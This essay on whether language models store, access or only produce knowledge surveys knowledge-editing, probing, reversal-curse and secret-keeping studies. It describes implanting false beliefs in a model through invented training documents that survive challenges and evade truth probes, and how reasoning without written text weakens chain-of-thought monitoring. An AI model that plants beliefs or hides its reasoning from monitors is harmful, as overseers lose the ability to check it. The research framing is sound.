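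One reason for caution is that ROME scored above 96 percent on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so tracing had few failures to predict. But they got much the same result with other measures of success, another dataset and another model. Tracing also barely predicted how well they could erase or strengthen a fact. They write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They suggest that information builds up gradually across the layers, so an edit in one place can override what other layers contribute.

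This weakens Budding's argument more than she acknowledges. She accepts that tracing may miss the relevant mechanism, or catch only part of one that spans several layers. But if editing a layer that doesn't store the Eiffel Tower's location can still change where the model places the tower, then a successful edit shows only that sentences about the tower all pass through a point where a strong enough signal can override what the model had stored. It doesn't show that the original fact had a single mechanism behind it. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva's finding that different tasks draw on distinct parameters for the same fact also counts against a single mechanism.

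### Whether the change spreads

An edit should also carry over to related facts, as with Messi's league and country in the previous section. The results are less encouraging than the Brandenburg Gate example suggests. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a test for this and found that prominent editing methods often failed to update related facts consistently. ROME can make GPT-2 XL give Rome as the capital of Canada, but according to *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), its edits do much worse when the test reverses the fact or uses synonyms. The paper compares the results to "brittle patterns of token expression" and doubts that they amount to factual knowledge. An edited model can also return to its original answer when certain text comes before the question, and *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge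 Editing* (2025) calls such edits superficial.

The clearest failures come from very simple questions. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine recent editing methods. In one example, they changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. An edited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended, but it also tends to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". On one widely used dataset, edited versions of Llama 3 8B gave the new answer 96 to 98 percent of the time for the plain sentence and 67 to 77 percent of the time for the negated one. On another dataset, they gave the new answer to the negated sentence only 4 to 8 percent of the time, but the edits also worked less well there in the first place.

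Small models may simply be bad at completing negated sentences, edited or not. But Liu and colleagues also ran a test without negation, in which they asked edited models whether the new statement was true or false. On the first dataset, edited versions of another small model, Qwen2.5 7B, gave the new answer 65 to 94 percent of the time when completing the sentence, but called the same statement true only 27 to 37 percent of the time when asked to judge it.

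These failures would count against the storage view if models held all their facts this way. They probably don't, because models learn ordinary facts from many documents, not from a single adjustment to a matrix. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared these two ways of adding a fact directly. For each of 24 false claims (one was that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F), they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the claim for granted, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They also tried a recent surgical editing method, and stating the claim in the model's instructions.

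Training on documents worked far better than surgical edits, which did poorly throughout. Models trained on documents used the cake claim when writing code for a smart oven or estimating what bakeries spend on maintenance. They mostly kept their new beliefs when the researchers told them that their training had included something false and asked them to reason from first principles. They also mostly kept them through four rounds of debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. Models given the claim in their instructions used it in related tasks too, but often gave it up when challenged.

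The more absurd claims didn't take hold as well. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it an error when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The implanted claims were false, so none of them could be knowledge, but they show that a model can store a piece of information in a way that affects many different tasks. An encyclopedia can't do this, and a surgically edited model mostly doesn't.

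### Representing something, and getting it wrong

All of that evidence comes from behaviour. Looking inside the model for a representation of a fact means checking Millière and Buckner's two requirements from the first section. An internal state must carry information about what it represents (the *information condition*), and the system must use that information (the *use condition*).

Subject-verb agreement is a simple example. In "The keys to the cabinet", the subject is plural, so the next word should be "are", not "is". To test the information condition, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict from the model's activations whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe works on new sentences, the activations contain the information. But the model might never use it, so researchers also remove it from the activations and leave the rest unchanged. If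 the model then starts getting its verbs wrong, it was relying on the information.

A representation must also be capable of being wrong. Suppose a state in a frog's brain occurs when a fly goes past, and sometimes when a bee does. If the state stands for whatever causes it, then it stands for "fly or bee" and is never wrong. Many philosophers avoid this problem by appealing to the state's function. On their view, evolution kept the state because it helped frogs catch flies, so the state is wrong when a bee triggers it. Training can similarly give functions to a network's states. If a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, researchers can check whether a probe reads "plural" from the activations, and whether correcting the activations also corrects the verb.

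It is harder to show that a model knows facts about the world than that it knows grammar. Next-token training reinforces internal states that help predict text, and it isn't obvious that this gives a state the function of tracking where the Eiffel Tower is. Millière and Buckner cite an argument by Mollo and Millière that later training on human preferences can supply such a function.

### Tests for belief, and what probes find

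A model could represent where the Eiffel Tower is without having anything like a belief about it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes looking for an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses to determine what it writes. The paper gives four requirements for such a tag, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

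*Accuracy* means that the tag should mostly be right about things the model can be expected to have learned. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, which requires assuming at first that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because on any list of well-established facts, "true" goes together with properties such as "easy to check online" or "accepted by most Westerners", and a probe could pick up one of those instead.

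Azaria and Mitchell trained early truth probes on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", with impressive accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that none of the sentences contained a negation. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. It stayed low even when the training data included some negated sentences, so the probes were not detecting truth.

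*Coherence* rules out that kind of failure. If the tag marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change the result. Researchers can test coherence even where nobody knows the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the tag shouldn't mark both answers as true. Coherence isn't enough on its own either, since "what most Westerners believe" can be fairly coherent too.

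*Uniformity* means that the same way of reading the tag should work for cities, numbers and other subjects. In 2024, the evidence was mildly unfavourable. Marks and Tegmark had found that the direction in the activations separating true from false could differ even between closely related statements, such as positive and negative sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as partly a practical requirement, since a model might track truth in a piecemeal way that researchers can't yet read, and better tools could reveal more order in it.

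*Use* means the same as in the use condition, but it is harder to test for truth than for grammar because what a model writes depends on its aims as well as its beliefs. A model that aims to deceive needs accurate beliefs as much as one that aims to inform. Researchers can still test for use by changing the model's activations. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to keep dry in the rain. If pushing its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" makes it recommend a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it was using the tag.

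By 2025, truth probes were more robust, and Slocum and colleagues used one to test their implanted claims. They trained the probe on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, checked that it worked on other sets of simple statements, and applied it to the edited models. In models trained on invented documents, the probe usually classified the implanted falsehood as true and the real fact as false, except for the most absurd claims.

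A probe meant to detect what a model believes is working properly if it classifies a false claim as true, but it can't show that the model knows anything. More worryingly, the same probe also classified claims as believed when the researchers had only put them in the model's instructions, although the models often abandoned those claims when challenged. At least in this experiment, the probe couldn't distinguish settled beliefs from claims the model had accepted only temporarily.

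Slocum and colleagues then tried a stricter test. They implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to separate the false ones from true statements, testing each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes detected most of the falsehoods, but they missed all the implanted claims about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five plausible claims about earlier events. For those claims, these simple probes found no general difference between planted falsehoods and ordinary facts. The differences they did find don't necessarily reflect disbelief, because the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than normal web pages do, and the probes may have picked up traces of that.

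### What is left of the storage view

The simplest storage view, that encoding a truth is enough for knowing it, counts too much as knowledge. Suppose someone made a targeted edit to insert a true fact into a model, and the model then completed the relevant sentence correctly but called the same statement false when asked. Its parameters would encode the fact in some sense, but it would be odd to say that the model knew it.

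A narrower version, which is much easier to defend, holds that a model knows a stored truth only if its parameters hold it in a form that many related tasks can draw on. This answers the encyclopedia objection, and the experiments with invented documents make it plausible that ordinary training stores at least some facts in this way. It also doesn't require each fact to be stored in one place, which is an advantage because tracing gives little guidance about where to edit. But it gives up some of what Davies wanted, because several partly separate mechanisms, rather than a single one, might support those tasks.

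The narrower version also keeps the idea that a model still knows things when it isn't running, much as people do while asleep. But only the ability to form a representation lasts, because the activations that probes read are temporary. This ability can be real even if nobody finds a sentence-like record in the parameters.

This brings the storage view close to the access view, since whether a stored fact counts as knowledge now depends on what the model can do with it. The two still disagree about a fact that the model uses in some tasks but doesn't give when asked directly. The Oasis example from the first section is a borderline case. If the model can only fill in the club's name in the original passage, the fact is too isolated to count even on the narrower storage view. If the fact also shapes what the model writes about Manchester's music venues, a defender of the storage view can reasonably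 say that the model knows it but has trouble recalling it.

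## Facts a model holds but does not produce

The output view holds that a model knows only what it writes. The main evidence against this view comes from experiments in which a model keeps getting a question wrong, even though its activations or its behaviour on a closely related task point to the right answer.

### Measuring knowledge by ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, wanted to compare the facts a model encodes with the facts it expresses, so they needed one measure that works for both. Instead of marking a single answer, they collect many plausible answers to a question, give each one a score, and count how often a right answer outscores a wrong one:

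$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\,[\,S(a) > S(w)\,]$$

Here *A* is the set of right answers, including different ways of writing the same one, *W* is the set of plausible wrong answers, and *S* is the scoring method. The bracket is 1 if the right answer has the higher score and 0 otherwise, including for ties. *K* is 1 when every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, which Gekhman and colleagues treat as perfect knowledge. Random scores would give about 0.5. The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question, but the experiments used only one wording each to limit computation.

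An external score uses only the probabilities the model gives to tokens, while an internal score can also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a clearly higher average *K* than any external score.

Suppose the question is what the capital of Australia is, and there are four candidate answers with these invented scores:

| Answer | External score | Internal score |
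|---|---|---|
| Canberra (right) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| The city of Canberra (right) | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Sydney (wrong) | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Melbourne (wrong) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Two right answers and two wrong ones make four pairs. The external score ranks the right answer higher in only one pair (Canberra over Melbourne), so *K* is 0.25. The internal score does so in all four, so *K* is 1. A model like this would usually answer Sydney, even though the score from its activations ranks both versions of the right answer above the wrong ones.

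One question in the study was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, "Volvo" 0.012, and "Volvo Buses" almost nothing. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs, and the right answer had the higher probability in three of them. When the researchers showed the model each answer and measured how strongly it tended to call that answer correct, the right answer scored higher in five pairs. With a probe on the model's activations, the right answer scored higher in all eight.

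But the probe's score for "Volvo Buses" was only 0.465, and "Volvo" beat "BMW Group" by just 0.080 to 0.065. If the probe had been used to classify each answer separately, with a cut-off of 0.5, it would have rejected all six. A perfect *K* means that the right answers rank above the wrong ones, which can happen even when all the scores are very low.

Even so, *K* is stricter than some earlier measures. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) checked whether the right answer appeared among a model's most probable next tokens. They counted any token that shared three consecutive characters with the right answer as a match, so "Canada" would have matched "Canberra". On one dataset, Llama 3 8B answered correctly 17.2 percent of the time but had a match among its top five tokens 57.9 percent of the time.

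### Right answers that never come up

Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2) on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked whom someone married, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, and which label represents a musician. They chose these questions because each has one clear answer that is hard to guess. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and had another model mark them. If the samples didn't include the right answer from their dataset, they added it.

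The internal score came from a simple probe. The three external scores were the model's probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and its probability of calling the answer correct when asked to check it. The probe did better than all three for every model and every type of question. Its average relative advantage over the best external score was 40 percent, which would, for example, raise *K* from 0.5 to 0.7. The advantage ranged from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma.

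The best external score always came from having the models check answers. They can judge answers that they rarely produce, so part of the gap between what they write and what they encode is visible without looking inside them.

On 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet on 9 percent of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2 percent under a stricter count, which required that no version of the right answer came up and that its probability was below 1 percent. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because the paper's counts imply that on an average question about a spouse, the right answer had to outrank roughly 220 different wrong ones.

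Even when the list of answers always included the right one, the probe ranked it first for only 32 percent of questions. The model's own greedy answers were right for 21 percent.

### Does the probe know, or the model?

The probe can't have learned who makes the Volvo B58. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 other questions and removed overlaps that could have given away facts in the test. It is also a linear classifier, which adds up the model's activations with fixed weights, so whatever separates "Volvo Buses" from "BMW" has to come from the model. But the probe, unlike the model, is given the candidate answers, so it can pick "Volvo Buses" from a list without being able to produce the name.

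The probe might also pick up on something other than truth, such as how an answer looks. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had small models write conclusions to logical arguments. Ten visible features, such as length and completeness, predicted which conclusions were right at least as well as probes did. The probe for hidden knowledge may likewise have partly learned what a database entry looks like, because every right answer in its training data matched the wording of a database exactly, while the wrong answers were samples from the model. That could raise its score, but it wouldn't help much with choosing between two ordinary names for someone's husband.

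Villuri and colleagues also argue that much of what others call hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. They gave a 0.6-billion-parameter model 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The model answered "yes" every time, although half of the conclusions didn't follow. A probe scored a valid conclusion higher than an invalid one about 96 percent of the time, but the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" also ranked them correctly 89 percent of the time. The model always answered "yes" because its score for "yes" was always higher, and shifting the cut-off by a constant raised its accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe had almost no advantage over the output scores.

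A badly placed cut-off can't explain the 40 percent gap, though, because *K* depends only on the order of the scores, and adding the same number to every score doesn't change their order. One of the three external scores was also very similar to the yes-or-no score that worked well for logic. The two studies may differ because recalling who wrote a book is unlike checking an argument whose premises are all in the context. As in the logic study, how much hidden knowledge researchers find depends on which external scores they have tried, and a better one could shrink the gap.

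The activations might also reflect something that any language model would pick up, such as how hard a question is. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on another model's activations generally did about as well as probes on the model's own. But the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, which could hide any advantage of using a model's own activations. On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, probes on a model's own activations did modestly but consistently better for facts, and no better for mathematics. This suggests that some of the signal about facts is specific to the model, though predicting success is an easier task than ranking 200 names.

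None of this shows that the model uses the information. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports training one probe to find the right option and another to find the option the model was going to choose. Both worked, and they often identified different options. So a model's activations can contain the right answer even when the model is about to give a wrong one. That signal meets the use condition from the previous section only if it affects what the model does.

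### Encoding and recall

Calderon and colleagues avoid this problem by testing only behaviour, as in the Oasis example. They also test the fact that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. To test encoding, they give the model the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and either let it continue or ask for the bassist's name. To test knowledge, they ask their four short questions without the article, two about the bassist and two about the band.

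The model answers each question eight times. Let *g(q)* be the share of gradable answers to question *q* that are right, *E* the set of encoding tests for a fact, and *Q* the set of short questions about it. Then:

$$\text{encodes} \iff \exists q \in E:\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{knows} \iff \forall q \in Q:\ g(q) > 0.5$$

A model encodes a fact if it usually gets it right in *some* context like the one it learned from, and knows the fact if it usually gets *every* short question about it right. Encoding requires only one such context because a single success is good evidence of storage, while a single failure is much weaker evidence that the fact is missing. The article doesn't contain Paterson's name, and nobody could work it out from the other members of the band, so a model that supplies it must have stored it. Knowing requires every question because whether a model knows a fact shouldn't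 depend on how someone happens to ask.

The two standards also guarantee some gap between encoding and knowing. If a model had a 90 percent chance of passing each of the four questions, and the results were independent, it would pass all four only 66 percent of the time. Results for the same fact aren't independent, so the real effect is smaller, but the size of the gap still depends partly on the choice of standards.

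The researchers had the models answer the short questions both with and without first writing out their reasoning, which the researchers call thinking. They used the results to sort facts into profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in the four main profiles for each of the 13 models, all from 2025. A fifth profile, for facts that a model doesn't encode but gets right by thinking, contains at most 3.2 percent of facts for any model.

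| Model | Not encoded | Encoded, never recalled | Recalled only with thinking | Recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.5 | 11.4 | 12.6 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 18.1 | 13.0 | 66.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.4 | 26.9 | 19.2 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 14.0 | 19.0 | 20.3 | 43.5 |
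| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 10.3 | 65.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 14.9 | 28.1 | 14.6 | 41.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3 | 32.8 | 7.4 | 23.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The smallest Gemma model lacks most of the facts. The larger ones encode far more, including more that they can't recall.

Recall is worst for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 percent of facts from the most visited fifth of the articles and 94.5 percent from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6 percent of the popular ones and 63.3 percent of the obscure ones. Rewording a question made no detectable difference in 104 statistical tests, but asking it in the opposite direction did make a difference.

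In models trained to reason before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they encoded but couldn't recall directly, and less than 20 percent of the facts they didn't encode. Thinking also made these models right more consistently, which it wouldn't do if it only made them try a wider range of guesses. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model reach facts it has already stored.

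### The reversal curse

Language models were already known to struggle when a question reverses a fact they can state. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time. Given the parent and asked for the celebrity child, it succeeded for only 33 percent of the pairs it had just produced, even with ten attempts at each. For instance, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son.

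"The Reversal Curse" also tested models trained on invented facts, such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. After training on sentences that put the description first, the largest version of GPT-3 could name the person from the description 96.7 percent of the time, but could almost never give the description from the name. Models trained on sentences that put the name first couldn't name the person from the description, and gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Models could easily reverse a fact when the sentence was in their context, so these failures weren't due to an inability to make the inference.

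Calderon and colleagues found a milder form of the reversal curse in newer models. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9 percent of the facts it encoded when asked in the original direction and 74 percent when asked in reverse. But when the questions came with four possible answers, nine of the 13 models found the reverse questions easier than the original ones, and the rest found them about equally hard. The researchers infer that the models store the link in both directions and that the curse is a failure of recall.

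That inference is weaker than it looks, because the options themselves may help the model answer. Suppose a model has learned only that Love and Money's bassist was Bobby Paterson. If someone asks which band Paterson helped to form, it may be unable to answer. If the question lists four bands, the model can start from each band and recall its bassist, in the direction it learned. It would then pick the right option without having learned any link from Paterson to the band.

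In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) report evidence that models can hold facts they do not produce. They trained six chat models on invented facts about people, with the name before the description. Asked to name the person from the description, the models scored under 4 percent, but they scored 65 to 78 percent when given four options. When the training sentences put the description first, the models scored 85 to 94 percent without options and only 22 to 31 percent with them, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. When told to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the models usually started from a name, which helps only if they have learned to get from names to descriptions.

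A model may need to store a fact and its reverse separately. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that hide words in a sentence and make the model fill them in. These methods largely removed the reversal curse on some sets of invented facts, but only if the training sometimes made the model predict the name that normally comes first. Even then, the activations for a fact and its reverse stayed far apart, as if the model had stored them as two entries. The models were small, and the tests could have missed a more complicated link between the two sets of activations.

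If that is right, some of the "recall failures" in the table are gaps in storage. The answer to both encoding tests for Paterson is the bassist, so a model that stored the fact only in that direction would count as encoding it, and its failure to name the band would count as a recall failure. Thinking cut GPT-5's gap between the two directions from 9 points to 2, but a model could narrow the gap by listing likely bands and checking each one. The evidence for stored facts that a model can't recall is therefore strongest for questions in the original direction, especially about obscure facts.

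### Recognising, recalling and knowing

In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford described a case much like that of Williamson's Kerry. A man called Jean insists he knows no English history, but in a quiz he hesitantly gives the right year for Queen Elizabeth I's death. He gets other dates right too, and it turns out he once had to learn them. Radford thought Jean knew the date even though he wasn't sure of it and didn't believe it. Some philosophers reply that he did believe it without realising, and others that he didn't know it.

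If Jean did know the date, he presumably knew it before the quiz began, since answering taught him nothing about Elizabeth. That is a problem for the output view. Similarly, a model that gives Bobby Paterson's name after a few lines of the article must have stored the name earlier. The answer to 299 × 89 is different because it probably wasn't stored anywhere. A defender of the output view who replies that the stored name is only a tendency to write something, and becomes knowledge only when written, would also have to say that Jean didn't know the date until he said it, which is hard to believe.

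Radford's example gives much less support to the claim that the model has hidden knowledge about the Volvo B58, because Jean comes up with the right date himself. A closer comparison would be a man who almost always answers 1558, never says 1603, and whose brain scan changes slightly when he hears "1603". Most people would say he doesn't know when Elizabeth died, even if some trace of the date remains in his memory.

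Someone can pick the right answer without knowing it, either by ruling out the other options or by guessing, which works one time in four when there are four options. Being able to recall a fact also doesn't guarantee being able to recognise it. The models that Lin and colleagues trained on descriptions could produce names that they couldn't pick from a list.

The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have an account that suits such cases. In *Fragmentation and Information Access* (2021), they argue that to predict what a person will do, one has to specify both what information the person has and which purposes it is available for. For example, a fluent English speaker can confirm at once that "dreamt" ends in "mt", but may be stumped when asked for an English word that ends in "mt".

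On this account, a model may be able to use the fact about Oasis and the Boardwalk club to complete an article but not to answer a quiz question. Whether to call that knowledge depends on which tasks matter to the person asking. For someone who wants a quick answer, the model doesn't know the fact, but its presence in the model matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether more training data would help.

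The account also separates behavioural evidence from probe evidence. The model itself completes the article, so a fact that it encodes by Calderon and colleagues' test is available to it for at least one purpose. A probe is a tool researchers use to read the model's activations. When a probe finds the right answer but the model can neither write it nor pick it out when asked to check, nobody has yet found a task for which the model can use that information. The probe results support the claim that models carry more information than they express, but the case against the output view rests mostly on behaviour.

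### What a wrong answer shows

A model that gives a wrong answer may still hold the right information. How likely this is depends on the model. GPT-5 encoded about 75 percent of the facts it failed to recall even with thinking. For the smallest Gemma model, the figure was 13 percent. Both figures are for facts from Wikipedia, which models have very likely seen in training, so they don't apply to the contents of somebody's private letters.

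In these experiments, the model failed to give the right answer to harmless questions about bands and buses. Difficulty with recall is enough to explain these failures, so a wrong answer isn't a sign that the model is hiding what it knows.

The most promising way for a user to get such a fact out of a model is to let it reason before answering. Adding some background can also help. Offering a choice of answers is riskier, because the model will usually pick one whether or not it holds the fact. Asking again often doesn't help. Gemma, for example, never wrote the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts at the question about the Volvo B58.

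## Answers that exist only once the model writes

A model that can supply Bobby Paterson's name must have stored it before anyone asked. The product of 299 and 89 is different, and so is the number a chatbot says it is thinking of when a user wants to play a guessing game. The best argument for the output view starts from cases like these. It has three premises:

- A long calculation has to pass through text, because one pass through the network can only do so much.
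- Apart from the text, nothing that the model computes along the way lasts.
- Knowing something requires a lasting state.

If all of these are true, a model knows the result of a long calculation only once it has written the result down. This claim is narrower than the output view, because it doesn't cover stored facts that a model can produce in one go, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

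### How much a model can work out without writing

Researchers use "depth" to mean the limit on how many steps in a row a model can take in one pass. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes written reasoning as notes that let the model get around this limit.

In principle, notes are enough for a calculation of any length. In *Memento and Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) compares a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes, photographs and tattoos. Barak points out that a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, also works in small steps that each use little information, yet can compute anything a computer can.

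Whether a model needs written steps depends on how much it can work out in one pass, and that amount is growing. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without written steps when the base model (the model after pretraining) has a lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text better. Some changes to the architecture also help. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the pseudonymous draganover (2026) gathers further evidence for the link with perplexity. So a multiplication that one model has to write out may take its successor only a single pass.

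The premise that long calculations must pass through text fairly describes most current models, but new designs could weaken it further. In a looped transformer, activations pass through the same layers several times before the network produces a token. According to Hashim, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's Astra model uses this technique, and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra still has to write out most long calculations. Current models feed each word they produce back in as the next input. A more radical design would feed back activations instead, and researchers call this kind of reasoning "neuralese". A long calculation could then finish inside the network without being written out, which would make the premise false.

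### What later tokens can look back at

When a language model processes later tokens, it can use things it computed earlier but never wrote, through its cache of keys and values. The premise that only text lasts is therefore false as stated.

Lindsey and colleagues found a clear example when they had Claude 3.5 Haiku write rhyming couplets. In one, the first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Activations for "rabbit" were already present at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these activations, the model ended the line with "habit", and when they put in activations for "green", it ended the line with "green". This suggests the model was working towards a word that was not yet in the text.

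The plan lasts for the length of the line and shapes every word in it, which is most of what one could ask of a lasting state. A defender of the output view can reply that the plan adds nothing, since anyone with the weights could recompute it from the text, but a plan that can be recomputed still exists.

An unwritten result is less useful than a written one. Suppose a network has 60 layers and computes a number at layer 40. When the model processes later tokens, it can use that number only from layer 41 upwards, which leaves 20 layers to work with it. If the model writes the number down, the next pass receives it as input at the first layer and can use all 60.

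### The secret number

A weaker version of the premise is still true, because the text and the parameters together determine the activations, and the only randomness is in how the sampler picks a token.

Suppose a user asks a model to think of a number from 1 to 10 without saying it, and the model replies that it has one. If the activations encode a 7 at that point, they will encode a 7 every time a conversation reaches that point in the same words (ignoring small rounding errors in the hardware). A person who thought of 7 could have thought of 4. A model's choice can vary in that way only through the sampler, and everything the sampler picks goes into the text. So if the model has made a fresh random choice, the text must contain it, at least indirectly. For example, a model could in principle tie the number to whether its reply happened to begin with "Sure" or "Okay".

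That leaves open whether the model has a number at all, and researchers can check this in a way that they can't with people. They copy the conversation at the point where the model says it has chosen, then continue each copy differently. In one copy they ask whether the number is 1, in another whether it is 2, and so on. None of the copies can influence the others. If the model really has a number and answers honestly, the rates *p* at which it says yes to each of the ten questions have to add up to 1:

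$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i = 1$$

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, ran this test on 17 models, asking each question 200 times. For 11 of the models, the sum was 0.05 or less. These models wrote that they had a number between 1 and 10, but across the copies they answered no to each of the ten numbers. Each no is reasonable on its own, because a guess from 1 to 10 is usually wrong.

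The yes rates of three models added up to nearly 1, including 1.085 for one version of GPT-4o, but this doesn't show that the models had chosen a number. A model that said yes to every question a tenth of the time would also score 1. GPT-4o's sum rose to 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3 and fell to 0.08 for numbers from 1 to 20. It also said yes mostly to 7 and to numbers ending in 7, which people also favour.

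Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to "a fundamental architectural deficiency". That seems too strong, because the architecture allows a model to compute a number and use it later. The activations at the words "I've thought of an integer" depend only on the text up to that point, so they are identical in every copy, and each copy can use them later. A model that computed a 7 there could answer all ten questions correctly. But it would give the same number to everyone who used the same words.

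The models that reason in writing did no better, but they had little chance to. The researchers themselves wrote the reply "Got it! I've thought of an integer between 1 and 10", so the models had no earlier reasoning in which to write down a number.

### Hangman and twenty questions

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof that a model can't keep a secret if it has access only to the public conversation. Suppose a model is hosting a game of hangman that has reached the pattern "_ a _ _", both "jazz" and "hand" still fit, and the player guesses Z. The host has to say yes if the secret is "jazz" and no if it is "hand". But the text is the same in both cases, so the model will give the same answer, or say yes and no with the same probabilities, whichever word is supposed to be the secret.

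The proof shows that one text can't support two different secrets. It doesn't rule out a host that always picks "jazz" when someone types "Let's play Hangman!". That host would need no private notes and would never contradict itself, and the player wouldn't know the word, at least in the first game. So although Baldelli and colleagues present the theorem as ruling out any consistent secret, it supports only the conclusion that a randomly chosen secret, one that could have been different, has to be written down.

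The tested models didn't behave like the host who always picks "jazz". After four turns of hangman, the researchers split the game into copies. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word, and in the others they asked it to confirm or reject that word and four others that also fit. A model passed a game if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the rest. The table shows the percentage of 50 games that each model passed, depending on what it could see besides the conversation.

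| Model | Nothing else | All its earlier reasoning | Short private notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 94 | 76 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 82 | 98 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 94 | 92 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12 | 98 | 100 |

All four models reason in writing before they reply, so in the "nothing else" games a model could write a word in its reasoning and then lose it when the software discarded the reasoning. Baldelli and colleagues say that standard chat interfaces also discard reasoning between turns, and they recorded the failure in the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude apps of late 2025. Memory products that look up earlier parts of a conversation didn't help either, passing at most 14 percent of games, because the secret was never in the conversation.

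Without their reasoning, the models failed in different ways. GPT-OSS 20B tended to deny every word, including the one it had revealed in another copy, while the 120B version often confirmed several. In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness so that a medical student could practise diagnosis. The plain models passed this task 2 to 26 percent of the time. A student using such a system could be trying to diagnose a patient who has no particular illness.

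These results fit the output view well. The private notes are text, typically under 100 tokens, and they let the model have a secret word instead of improvising one. A defender of the output view has to say that the relevant text is the text currently in the context, because a model that wrote "jazz" and then lost the note is no better off than one that never wrote it.

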